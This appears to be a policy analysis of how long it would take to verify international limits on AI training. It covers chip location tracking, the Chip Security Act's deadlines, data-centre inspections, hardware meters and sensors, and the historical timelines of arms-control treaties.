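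Verifying the location of AI chips required little new technology, and the delay since 2024 had little to do with cost or missing hardware. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that Nvidia's chips already contain the necessary key and that developers had demonstrated the method on its H100 chips. IAPS estimated that the software work would cost under $1 million and might take as little as six months. It also estimated that 100 to 500 landmark servers would be enough, at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Transformer cites a *Financial Times* estimate that smugglers moved about $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips into China in three months.

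### The Chip Security Act

The *Chip Security Act* (2025) was introduced in the U.S. Senate on 8 May 2025. Eight House members from both parties introduced a companion bill a week later, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The original text gave the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification for exported AI chips.

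Within ten weeks, that deadline had doubled from 180 days to one year in a marked-up draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), dated 15 July 2025. The draft also accepts regular audits or certified inventories in place of timed replies. That same month, the Semiconductor Industry Association and other trade groups asked for a full feasibility review before Congress legislated. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, assumes that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines. The timing fits, but Rehman, who admits to having no legal experience, offers no direct evidence. The industry was right that hardware is slow, since major changes to a chip's design usually take two to three years. But software checks need no such changes, and later versions of the bill do not direct Commerce to require them.

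The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026, ten months after its introduction. The Semiconductor Industry Association was still calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replied that Nvidia, a member of the association, had called software-based verification "technically feasible to develop". The trade groups also wanted proof that the technology worked at global scale before any mandate, but that proof is hard to get without deploying the technology.

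Around November 2026, Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, described his technical talks with Nvidia about chip tracking in an interview. He said the company's representatives had told him "yeah, of course we can do this", though never in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

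On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, agreed to add the bill to the annual defence package, which Congress has passed every year for half a century.

The bill was already on the agenda before the scandal, because Representative Bill Huizenga had offered it as an amendment to the defence package in June. The scandal probably made it harder to remove. In 2025 Nvidia led a lobbying campaign, with White House support, that stripped a different chip bill from that year's package. As with thalidomide in 1962, public alarm helped a bill that had already been drafted. Huang's troubles raised fears about China, and the Chip Security Act addresses smuggling, so a tool that could one day help enforce a pause in AI training moved forward for other reasons.

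Congress had not released the final text by 4 December. People familiar with the negotiations told Eastland that it had changed little, so the best guide is Huizenga's version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). The table shows that version's deadlines, assuming the president signs the package on 31 December 2026.

| Step | Time allowed | Latest date |
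|---|---|---|
| Commerce reports to Congress on possible mechanisms | 210 days after enactment | 29 July 2027 |
| Commerce publishes a draft rule | 270 days after enactment | 27 September 2027 |
| Final rule; exported chips must have a security mechanism | 1 year after enactment | 31 December 2027 |
| First assessment of stronger mechanisms | 2 years after enactment | 31 December 2028 |
| Commerce may require the stronger mechanisms | 2 years after the assessment | 31 December 2030 |

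There are 44 months between the IAPS report of April 2024 and the end of 2027. The bill took 13 months to appear and another 19 to complete its last step before the defence package, and the rest is mainly rule-making. If IAPS was right about the engineering, that work accounts for about six of the 44 months. In an emergency, a government would not have to repeat all 44 months, because the research and drafting are done, but under the bill's current text a basic system would still take about a year.

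Even that system would leave much uncovered. The requirement would apply to chips that companies export, or that change hands or countries abroad, but not to chips inside the United States. Chips already in foreign data centres would not be covered until somebody moved or sold them. The register is optional, since the text says Commerce "may" record each chip's location and user. Commerce could also waive the requirements if it found that they were hurting American competitiveness and national security and that its other export powers could not solve the problem. An agreement to limit AI training would need fuller coverage, starting with American data centres.

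### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia has also built a tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, which it announced in December 2025 as software that lets customers monitor the health of thousands of chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs* explains that the software can also show roughly where the chips are. Nvidia has been developing the location feature around the same principle of timed replies, using its own servers as landmarks. The company had resisted proposals to put trackers in its hardware, saying, "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products."

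On 30 November 2026, days before Huang testified in Congress, Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas customers that specialise in renting out AI computing to use the tool. Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 data centre chips at the time, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

Fleet Intelligence probably covers less than 1% of installed AI chips. Nobody publishes a count of those chips, but Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia had shipped about four million Hopper chips and six million of the newer Blackwell. He counted each Blackwell as two, so the total was about seven million physical chips, of which Fleet Intelligence covers about 1.4%. Its share of all AI chips is lower because Nvidia has sold millions more since, and other companies make them too.

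That figure reflects adoption more than the technology itself. For most of its first year the software was optional, and a shell company planning to resell its chips in China had no reason to install it. The new requirement should help, because Nvidia can refuse to sell to customers who won't comply. But it covers only some customers, and it leaves a chip seller to check on its own buyers. To avoid that conflict of interest, CSET proposes that an independent operator certified by BIS run the landmark servers. CSET also proposes making a single body responsible for knowing where each chip is supposed to be, even after several changes of owner.

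### Inspecting data centres

Scher and Thiergart argue that governments could begin physical inspections immediately, without any of this technology. Inspectors would count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to make sure that none leave. Inspections work on old chips as well as new ones, and copying a chip's key would not help a thief get past them.

Inspectors can detect missing chips by checking a small random sample of serial numbers. Suppose an owner has secretly removed a tenth of the chips in a data centre. The chance that 30 randomly chosen chips are all still there is 0.9^30, or about 4%, so 30 checks would expose the removal about 96% of the time, whether the building holds 5,000 chips or 100,000. If only 1% of the chips were missing, inspectors would need about 300 checks for similar confidence.

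The arithmetic holds only if the inspectors are looking at real chips. In the smuggling case of March 2026, prosecutors allege that three men connected with the server maker Super Micro sent servers to China and set up dummies in their place, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to test whether the equipment runs and to check the labels for tampering. Rehman adds that the bill calls only for "periodic" audits, which, unlike surprise visits, could give owners time to move equipment around.

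Two checks cost less than a visit. An auditor can direct a live video tour, asking staff to open a particular rack or show a code, though real-time deepfakes have made video less trustworthy. BIS could also ask an owner to send a randomly chosen chip to the nearest US embassy within 24 to 48 hours, too little time to fetch it from another country. This would disturb data centres very little, because operators already replace faulty chips, at a rate of about 0.45% a year in a study of 1,056 advanced Nvidia chips. Embassies would need secure storage and staff who can spot a fake chip, and BIS would need the register to choose chips from.

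Inspections can also fail when inspectors visit only the sites that the owner declares. In the 1980s the International Atomic Energy Agency inspected Iraq's declared nuclear sites and missed a secret weapons programme. For AI, Scher and Thiergart suggest tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for hidden data centres. Developers can spread a training run across many small sites, which are hard to spot, while only a few manufacturers make the chips.

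Getting inspectors into data centres is harder. An exporter can make inspections a condition of sale, and BIS can make them a condition of an export licence, so the United States has some leverage over foreign buyers of its chips. It has no such leverage over Chinese data centres that use Chinese chips, nor does China over American data centres. Inspectors can enter those buildings only if both governments agree, so arranging to inspect a rival's data centres takes at least as long as negotiating that agreement.

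## Verifying what AI chips are used for

Inspectors can count every chip in a data centre without learning what the chips are used for. The same Nvidia chips can train a new model or run a finished one for customers, which is called *inference*. If the United States and China agreed to stop large training runs, either country could keep training without moving any chips from their registered addresses.

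Satellites and spies can show roughly how much computing infrastructure a rival is building, but in *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues doubt that these sources can reliably show what runs on it. Checking that a country is keeping an agreement therefore needs that country's cooperation. The country will want to protect its companies' models and its military's secrets, so most proposals are for ways to prove that a computation followed the rules without revealing the computation.

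### Accounting for chip-hours

The basic method resembles an audit. The operator of a data centre declares which jobs its chips ran. Inspectors confirm that those jobs are genuine, then check that they account for nearly all the chips' available time. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adds a final task, making sure that nobody has a hidden data centre outside the audit.

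A data centre with 10,000 chips provides 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month (one chip-hour is one chip working for an hour). If inspectors can confirm jobs worth 7 million, 200,000 chip-hours remain unexplained, too few to hide a banned training run that needs 2 million. But ten such data centres would together have 2 million unexplained chip-hours, and developers are learning to spread training over many sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on machines in different continents, over ordinary internet connections. It is unclear whether this approach can keep up with the largest models. If it can, inspectors will need to keep the number of unexplained chip-hours low even at small sites.

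The proposals for confirming jobs differ mainly in where the evidence comes from.

### Meters inside the chip

The chip itself is the most direct source of evidence about how it is used. Nvidia's H100 already counts its own arithmetic operations, and regulators could adapt those counters cheaply. But Nvidia included them to help programmers find faults, and a chip's owner can access them through firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip. Ansari thinks the counters could be good enough for regulating cooperative domestic companies but are the weakest option against an owner who wants to cheat.

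Engineers have proposed two designs that would be harder to fool. One scatters about 10,000 small security circuits across the chip. Each circuit holds an allowance that shrinks as the chip works, and controls logic the chip needs to run. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops working until a regulator sends a signed renewal. The circuits would need fewer than 40,000 transistors each, or about 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion in total. Ansari suspects that 40,000 is too few, because the circuits also need defences against attackers who extract secret keys by measuring a chip's power use.

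The other design is the Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee, or FlexHEG. It adds a separate processor, housed in a tamper-proof case, to monitor the instructions and data going to and from the AI chip. If somebody breaks into the case, the processor wipes its secret keys and can blow microscopic fuses that permanently disable the chip. According to Ansari, nobody had manufactured either design or tested one against a physical attack as of April 2026.

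Chipmakers have meanwhile added a related feature, *confidential computing*, for commercial reasons. It runs code in an isolated part of the chip that even the machine's owner cannot look into, and the chip can sign a statement of which code it ran. A company could use this to prove that a model had passed an agreed safety test without handing over the model. Baker and colleagues mention open-source software that already does a limited version of this. On Nvidia's H100, however, the feature does not work for jobs that run on several chips at once, and the largest training runs use thousands. Nvidia has indicated that a later generation will support such jobs.

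Security is the main reason to doubt all of these designs. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security rating, and a government would have far more skill and money. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw once the chip is made, so flawed chips might have to be replaced. As an illustration, Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

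The US and Chinese governments also have reason to distrust each other's chips. A Chinese official would have to believe that a monitoring circuit in an American chip did nothing else, but Harack and colleagues point out that nobody can check the whole structure of a finished leading-edge chip without destroying it. A chip that stops working without a foreign regulator's permission would also give that regulator's government strong leverage in unrelated disputes. One proposal would require several governments to approve before anyone could disable a chip, but so far it is only an outline.

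A meter can be useful even if it is possible to tamper with it. Ansari compares the problem to nuclear inspection, where a practical aim is to ensure that any tampering leaves evidence inspectors can find. A state laboratory could probably open and alter a single chip, but doing this to thousands would be extremely expensive. A hidden flaw planted at the factory would be more dangerous, because it would be in every chip of a production run.

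### Taps, power meters and repeat runs

Devices outside the chip avoid some of these problems. Their makers can put security ahead of speed and keep the design simple enough for both governments to examine.

One such device is a *network tap*, which records a random sample of the data that chips send to each other. When many chips train a model together, they constantly exchange large amounts of data about how to adjust it. Inference can work with much less traffic, because its inputs and outputs are mostly text. Inspectors can compare the tap's sample with the traffic the declared job should have produced. To protect secrets, the tap could record only a *cryptographic commitment*, a short code computed from the data that doesn't reveal them. The operator would later show the data to a computer in a neutral data centre, and the code would prove that they were unchanged.

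Scher and Thiergart favor a cruder version that needs no access to anyone's code. Inspectors would allow fast connections within groups of, for example, 128 chips, but limit the data going in and out of each group to a rate that is enough for text but far too low for a large training run spread over many groups. They think this would take only minor changes to existing technology. More thorough taps are harder to build, because the fastest links run between individual chips, and their hardware is proprietary and sometimes comes in the same package as the chip.

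A different approach combines power meters with partial repeats of the work:

1. During training, the operator saves copies of the unfinished model at intervals and sends the inspectors a commitment to each copy.
2. The inspectors choose a few of the intervals at random.
3. A computer cluster that both sides trust repeats the training for those intervals, and the inspectors check that the result roughly matches the next saved copy.
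4. Sensors at the data centre record power use and other physical signs of how hard the chips worked, and the inspectors compare the total with the declared jobs.

The repeats can confirm that a declared job happened but cannot reveal one that the operator left off the list, so the scheme also needs the sensors. Both the repeats and the sensors have gaps. Operators may be able to forge a training record that passes the repeat test, and researchers are still working on ways to expose such forgeries.

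Operators can also manipulate the sensor readings. Ansari cites software that recognised AI training from power use and similar signals with 95% accuracy, but the operators in that research were not trying to hide anything. Scher and Thiergart describe how an operator might hide training. Suppose training normally keeps chips about 40% busy and inference about 20%. An operator could slow its training until it looked like inference, though it would then need twice the time or twice the chips. A government determined to cheat might well accept that.

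*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* points out that false alarms are a practical problem for any of these devices. If each device raised a false alarm once in ten years, a data centre with 100,000 of them would have about 27 false alarms to investigate every day.

The trusted cluster in step 3 may be the slowest part to arrange. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspectors supply and guard the computers in an inner room, while the inspected country controls the space around it, searches people on their way out and blocks stray radio signals, possibly with a large metal cage. Scher and Thiergart expect that both sides would also need to trust every company involved in making the chips, and that building that trust might take years of joint work. Much of that work is both diplomatic and technical, so extra engineers would only partly speed it up.

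### The people in the building

Large AI projects are hard to keep secret because so many people work on them. In the developers' technical papers, Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. Inspectors could interview contributors, and an agreement could protect and reward those who report violations. Intelligence agencies could look for evidence as they do now, without anyone's permission.

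These personnel-based methods need the least preparation of any that Baker and colleagues considered. They require no new hardware, and regulators and arms inspectors have used them for decades. They also make technical cheating riskier, because a government would need engineers to tamper with its chips or sensors, and any of them might reveal it.

Nobody knows how well this would work against a state that confined a violation to a few loyal and closely watched employees. It may also work less well over time, because fewer people will know what a training run is for if AI systems take over more of the engineering. The method that is quickest to set up would then weaken just when AI is advancing fastest.

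### The published time estimates

Nobody has yet taken a chip meter or an international monitoring system for AI from decision to reliable use, so every published lead time is a forecast.

In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report for the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Aarne, Fist and Withers estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to build a secure on-chip mechanism. Much of the technology already exists. iPhones use on-chip security to block unauthorised apps, and Google uses it to check remotely that nobody has compromised its data centre chips. Leading firms' AI chips have many of the same features, so the authors expect that moderate effort would fill most of the gaps. The hardest part is protecting the mechanism from an owner who can take the chip apart.

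The estimate assumes that the firms commit to the work, which would probably take a law or a commercial incentive. CNAS suggests that the Commerce Department promise chip firms future access to export markets if they build in the security features, which would fund the research without public money.

According to Ansari, the full CNAS report allows a further four years after development for the mechanism to become widespread enough. That brings the total lead time to between five and a half and eight years. Ansari's own total of six to eight years or more is based on the same figures, so it does not independently confirm them.

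Scher and Thiergart, drawing on the literature and talks with experts, are somewhat more optimistic. They estimate two to five years for new chips with stronger security, including the time for those chips to make up most of the world's stock, and one to three years for adding a secure processor and a tamper-proof case to existing chips or servers.

Harack and colleagues listed types of agreement and rated whether states could verify each one now, and whether they could after five years of serious effort. Rules on data centre computations get a "no" today and a "yes" after five years. Detecting and responding to AI emergencies goes from "no" to "maybe", and rules on AI weapons remain hard to verify in both cases. They chose the five years as a condition, so the ratings do not show how long the work would take. Elsewhere they write of "a few years". They deliberately made pessimistic assumptions,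 for example that developers will be able to split training across small data centres with little loss of efficiency, so the ratings may be too pessimistic if those assumptions prove wrong.

Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, do not estimate when the technical methods will be ready. They expect determined states to be able to get around both on-chip and off-chip checks until there is substantial progress on a long list of research problems and practical needs, including funding, pilot programmes and people to test the prototypes by attacking them.

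| What people would have to build | Estimated time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Secure mechanism in new AI chips | 18 months to 4 years | CNAS |
| Wide deployment of that mechanism | about 4 more years | CNAS, as cited by Ansari |
| New chips with stronger security, including replacement of most of the stock | 2 to 5 years | Scher and Thiergart |
| Chips that can run models but not train them | at least 2 years, plus mass production | Scher and Thiergart |
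| Secure processor and case for existing chips | 1 to 3 years | Scher and Thiergart |
| Monitoring devices outside the chip | perhaps several months | Harack and colleagues |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | little preparation | Baker and colleagues |

The methods that a treaty would need most tend to take longer to build. Ansari rated 20 hardware-related methods on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". The ready ones, such as cloud companies' billing records, mostly help a government regulate companies on its own territory. Chip meters, proofs of how a model was trained and hardware off-switches would matter most to a treaty between rivals, and Ansari found all of them plausible but without working prototypes. Physical inspection was the only method for confirming a rival's claims that was ready to use. The ratings are one engineer's reading of published work,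 and companies or intelligence agencies may have made more progress in private.

### Replacing the old chips

A verification mechanism built into new chips does not cover the chips that companies have already installed. How much this matters depends on how fast the world's stock of AI computing power grows.

Let S be the computing power in place on the day when every new chip starts to carry the mechanism, and let the total grow by a factor g each year. After n years the total is S × g^n. If owners keep all their old chips running, an amount S still lacks the mechanism, so the old chips' share is 1 ÷ g^n and the rest is covered:

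*covered share = 1 − g^(−n)*

If the stock grows 2.3-fold a year, for example, old chips make up 43% of the total (1 ÷ 2.3) after one year, and the mechanism covers the other 57%. That growth rate is an assumption, so the table also shows a slower and a faster one.

| Growth in computing power per year | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 33% | 56% | 70% | 80% |
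| 2.3-fold | 57% | 81% | 92% | 96% |
| 3-fold | 67% | 89% | 96% | 99% |

An agreement that could tolerate 80% coverage would thus need about two years of 2.3-fold annual growth, while the four years in the CNAS estimate would bring coverage to 96%. Slower growth would mean a longer wait, and companies that want more computing power already complain about a shortage of chip manufacturing capacity, according to CNAS (2026). An agreement that stopped the production of AI chips would stop the turnover, because the covered share stays at zero when g equals 1. Governments that wanted both a production freeze and chip meters would have to get the meters into production before the freeze.

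The percentages also make the result look better than it is, because the old chips keep working. Owners have little reason to scrap them while demand is high. Renting an H100, a chip from 2023, cost more in 2026 than it had several years earlier. Old chips also become more useful for training as methods improve. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability about threefold each year. If that continued for four years, the uncovered chips would make up only 4% of the stock but could train a model that would have needed 81 times as many chips at the start.

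Delay leaves more computing power without the mechanism. If the world's computing power grew 2.3-fold a year and engineers took 18 months to get the mechanism into every new chip, the chips without it would have about 3.5 times today's total computing power. If engineers took four years, the multiple would be 28. Starting the work a year later would multiply either figure by another 2.3.

Replacing the chips already in use takes years, which is a strong reason to build the mechanism into new chips before anyone has decided to use it. CNAS points out that governments can leave the features switched off and still respond quickly to a new threat. Even a dormant mechanism carries risks, because hackers might find a way to turn it on and buyers abroad might choose another supplier. But with the mechanism already in place, governments wouldn't have to wait for chips to be replaced after a warning,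 and no amount of money spent at that point could remove the wait as quickly.

Ansari adds a deadline that applies with or without a warning. Governments can require a chip mechanism only while a few companies in a few friendly countries make nearly all advanced chips. Ansari thinks this leverage could fade by about 2032 on pessimistic assumptions, or by about 2036 on optimistic ones. A project that began at the end of 2026 and took five and a half to eight years would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034, so on the pessimistic assumptions even the fastest version would come too late.

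### Retrofits and inspections

One argument for waiting is that governments wouldn't need new chips. After a warning, they could attach devices to existing chips and send in inspectors. This argument has good support. Harack and colleagues think focused work might produce off-chip devices within several months. Scher and Thiergart expect one version of FlexHEG to take less than two years to design and test, after which engineers could fit it to existing chips.

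Designing a device takes less time than installing it everywhere. Baker and colleagues estimate that inspectors might need a sensor or tap for every data centre chip, or millions in total, to leave only a small share of computing unexplained. One sensor per rack of servers would be far cheaper but would leave more computing unexplained. Factories could make many of the sensors in parallel, so money and urgency would speed up this work considerably, unlike the slow replacement of chips.

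Inspections could begin even sooner, and Scher and Thiergart emphasise that more access can often make up for missing technology. For example, if inspectors can see the code for a while, they can learn what each permitted job looks like on a power meter, and then go back to watching the meters. Because the inspectors would have seen valuable secrets, the host country might make them live on site and restrict their contact with home until the secrets were out of date, which Scher and Thiergart expect to take from months to a couple of years.

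The quick methods work best for simple rules. Cameras, limits on data traffic and power meters can help show that a data centre is not taking part in a huge training run. They cannot show that a company trained a particular model on permitted data, or that the model it sells is the one that passed a safety test. A ban on large training runs costs the industry much more than a licensing system that lets safe training continue, but it is probably easier to verify at short notice. A government that waits for a warning may therefore be able to verify only a ban.

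Baker and colleagues suggest that countries could start with whatever is ready and add more secure chips later. Off-chip devices leave a margin of error, which matters less in the early years, while dangerous training still takes a lot of computing power. Starting this way would greatly shorten the wait for a first, imperfect system, but governments would still have to agree to let foreign inspectors in.

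Countries could also make verification easier well before any negotiation. Scher and Thiergart advise against putting AI data centres in sensitive military facilities, and Harack and colleagues recommend keeping them away from other secret equipment, since governments don't want a rival's inspectors near their newest weapons. This advice is easy to follow when a company is choosing a site, but once a data centre is running inside a military base, following it means moving the chips.

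## Negotiating international agreements and bringing them into force

Rival governments rarely let each other's inspectors in without a treaty, and treaties take a long time. American, British and Soviet diplomats had been negotiating for almost five years before the final talks on the Partial Test Ban of 1963, which banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The treaty is famous for its speed because those final talks, held in Moscow, took less than two weeks.

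### Four clocks

A treaty's lead time has four parts. *Preparatory talks* run from the first official proposal, or the first official meeting of experts, until governments start bargaining over a text. *Formal negotiation* runs from then until the text is open for signature. During *ratification*, each country's own institutions, such as the US Senate, approve what its diplomats signed. Ratification ends with *entry into force*, when the treaty becomes legally binding, usually after a set number of countries have ratified it. The fourth part is building the *inspection system*, which means the rules, staff and equipment for checking compliance. This work can overlap with any of the other parts, so the total lead time can be shorter than the sum of the four.

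The table gives dates for eight agreements. The IAEA Statute founded the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty limits nuclear weapons to five countries. The INF Treaty eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched missiles of intermediate range, and New START capped the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons, and the Comprehensive Test Ban prohibits nuclear test explosions. The Montreal Protocol phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

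| Agreement | Preparatory talks began | Formal negotiation began | Open for signature | In force | First international checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA Statute | Dec 1953 | Feb 1956 | Oct 1956 | July 1957 | Jan 1961 (first inspection rules) |
| Partial Test Ban | Apr 1954 | Oct 1958 | Aug 1963 | Oct 1963 | none |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Oct 1958 | Aug 1965 | July 1968 | Mar 1970 | Feb 1972 (first inspection agreement under the treaty) |
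| INF Treaty | Dec 1979 | Nov 1981 | Dec 1987 | June 1988 | July 1988 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Aug 1968 | Mar 1980 | Jan 1993 | Apr 1997 | June 1997 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban | July 1976 | Jan 1994 | Sept 1996 | not in force | network unfinished |
| New START | Apr 2009 | May 2009 | Apr 2010 | Feb 2011 | Apr 2011 |
| Montreal Protocol | Mar 1977 | Dec 1986 | Sept 1987 | Jan 1989 | none (countries report their own data) |

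Some of the starting dates are judgement calls, especially in the first column. For example, one could also count the formal negotiation of the Chemical Weapons Convention from 1984, when diplomats in Geneva first had a mandate to draft a full text. That would shorten the negotiation from 154 months to about 107 but would not change any of the medians below.

| Agreement (months) | Preparation | Negotiation | Ratification | Start of negotiation to entry into force | Signature to first checks |
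|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA Statute | 26 | 8 | 9 | 17 | 51 |
| Partial Test Ban | 54 | 58 | 2 | 60 | – |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 82 | 35 | 20 | 55 | 43 |
| INF Treaty | 23 | 73 | 6 | 79 | 7 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 139 | 154 | 51 | 205 | 53 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban | 210 | 32 | over 360 | over 390 | over 360 |
| New START | 1 | 11 | 10 | 21 | 12 |
| Montreal Protocol | 117 | 9 | 16 | 25 | – |
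| **Median** | **68** | **33.5** | **13** | **57.5** | **47** |

The typical agreement on this list took nearly five years from the start of formal negotiation to entry into force, after more than five years of preparation. The three quickest all had a head start or a narrow purpose. New START's negotiators reused many of the definitions and inspection procedures from START, the earlier treaty it replaced. The Montreal Protocol added limits to a framework convention that countries had signed in 1985. The IAEA Statute created an agency but left its inspection rules for later, and writing them took longer than negotiating the Statute.

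How long ratification takes depends mainly on which countries have to ratify. The Partial Test Ban needed ratification from only the three countries that wrote it, and New START needed it from two. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed 65 ratifications and could not enter into force until two years after it opened for signature. The Comprehensive Test Ban needs ratification from all 44 countries on a list attached to the treaty, so any one of them can block it. Its drafters chose this rule because they wanted to bind every country that had a nuclear reactor and had joined the negotiations.

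Inspection systems took the least time to set up when a treaty had only two parties. The Pentagon created an inspection agency for the INF Treaty in January 1988, staffed it with officers borrowed from the armed services, and began inspections in July. New START's inspectors could draw on 15 years of similar inspections under START. For the Chemical Weapons Convention, a preparatory commission hired and trained inspectors during the four years of ratification, so the first inspectors went out within weeks of entry into force.

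### The treaties that are not in the table

The medians are almost certainly too low because the table overrepresents successful treaties, which people are more likely to remember. Seven of the eight agreements in the table entered into force, a much higher share than among attempts to control dangerous technology in general.

GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* (2026) describes the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed to put all atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union rejected the conditions and tested its own bomb in 1949. Governments spent more than six years negotiating inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention, which has none, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. In 1995 governments agreed to negotiate a ban on producing explosive material for nuclear weapons, but more than 30 years later they have not agreed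 on a text.

Adding these three failures to the eight agreements, and counting each as taking longer than any success, raises the median time from negotiation to entry into force from 57.5 months to 79 (just over six and a half years). The choice of three is arbitrary. If at least half of all attempts fail, there is no median time, because the typical attempt never enters into force.

Treaties can also end. The United States and Russia abandoned the INF Treaty in 2019, and New START expired in February 2026. That left the two countries without binding limits on their nuclear arsenals for the first time in over 50 years, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center.

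### The Partial Test Ban

On 1 March 1954 Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific, was more than twice as powerful as its designers expected. Fallout sickened people in the Marshall Islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. A month later the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for an end to nuclear tests.

Governments took four years to begin preparing seriously. In July and August 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to study how to detect secret nuclear tests, and recommended a worldwide network of about 170 control posts on land. The three nuclear powers opened formal negotiations on 31 October 1958 and soon stopped testing. New American data then suggested that underground tests would be harder to detect than the scientists had thought, and the two sides spent years arguing about inspections. By early 1963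 the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year on Soviet territory, and Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered two or three.

The Moscow talks of 15 to 25 July 1963 avoided the dispute over inspections by leaving underground nuclear tests out of the treaty. Each side could detect tests in the air, in space or under water from outside the other's borders, so no inspectors were needed. American and British diplomats had proposed a draft of this limited ban in August 1962. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the treaty on 5 August 1963, the US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19 in September, and it entered into force on 10 October.

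The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty ended most of the fallout that had alarmed people in 1954, but it did not slow the arms race. The superpowers carried out more tests after the treaty than before it, nearly all of them underground, while France and China refused to sign and went on testing in the atmosphere. If rivals negotiated an AI agreement after a warning, they would face a similar temptation to leave out whatever is hardest to check, as the treaty left out underground tests. For AI, that may be most of what happens inside a data centre.

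### Chernobyl and the two speeds of nuclear safety

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government said nothing until Swedish nuclear workers detected the radiation two days later. On 26 September, five months after the explosion, IAEA members adopted two conventions. The Early Notification Convention requires a country to warn others about an accident that might spread radioactive material across borders, and the other convention covers emergency assistance.

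The drafters met for about four weeks, in July and August, and started from the IAEA's existing guidelines. They required the consent of only three states for the Early Notification Convention, which entered into force 31 days after its adoption. The Option Space, a newsletter on AI geopolitics, argues in an essay on warning shots that the IAEA made this speed possible. The Soviet Union was already a member, so nobody had to persuade it to attend a conference run by the West. The agency also had technical experts whom both sides trusted and lawyers who could draft a treaty. The essay estimates that the work would probably have taken years without the agency.

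The conventions did not make any reactor safer. A country needs little more than a staffed telephone to meet its duty to warn its neighbours. Rules on how to build and run reactors affected energy policy and national pride, and they took much longer to agree. Experts started drafting the Convention on Nuclear Safety in 1992. States adopted it in June 1994, more than eight years after the explosion, and it entered into force in October 1996. Even then, governments only had to report on their own plants and hear other countries' comments, and inspections were not compulsory.

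Both speeds are relevant to AI. After a crisis, countries could plausibly agree within months to a duty to warn each other about escaped AI agents, if the text is drafted beforehand. Limits on how companies train models are more like the Convention on Nuclear Safety, and they would probably need much stronger checks than it has.

### The monitoring network that came first

In July 1976, 18 years before formal negotiations on a comprehensive nuclear test ban began, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a group of seismologists to study how countries could work together to detect underground tests. Political talks between the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union collapsed in 1980, but the seismologists kept meeting. They ran worldwide trials of data exchange in 1984 and 1991 and began another in 1995.

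When serious negotiations opened in January 1994, the diplomats already had a tested basis for the monitoring system. They finished the text in 32 months, close to the median, although the treaty was harder to negotiate than most. India blocked the text in Geneva, so Australia took it to the United Nations General Assembly, which adopted it in September 1996.

More than 170 countries have ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but it cannot enter into force until 44 listed countries have all ratified it, and nine of those ratifications are still missing. The US Senate voted the treaty down in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. A preparatory organisation in Vienna has already built about nine tenths of the planned 337 monitoring stations and laboratories, and its network detected North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006. But the organisation cannot send inspectors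 to a suspected test site until the treaty enters into force.

The seismologists' work on monitoring nuclear tests is a fairly good model for AI verification. Engineers from rival countries could design and test monitoring devices for data centres together for years before their governments want a treaty. This work costs little and does not commit any government to an agreement. But verification research alone cannot be expected to produce one, since even a nearly complete monitoring system has not persuaded the nine governments whose ratification the nuclear test-ban treaty still needs.

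### Whether a crisis brings rivals together

People who expect a warning to produce fast cooperation usually mention Cuba or Chernobyl. The longer list is less encouraging.

| Warning | What followed | Time from warning |
|---|---|---|
| Castle Bravo fallout, March 1954 | Partial Test Ban, August 1963 | 9 years 5 months |
| Cuban Missile Crisis, October 1962 | Moscow–Washington hotline agreement, June 1963 | 8 months |
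| Cuban Missile Crisis, October 1962 | Partial Test Ban, August 1963 | 10 months |
| Three Mile Island, March 1979 | no new treaty | – |
| Ozone hole, May 1985 | Montreal Protocol, September 1987 | 2 years 4 months |
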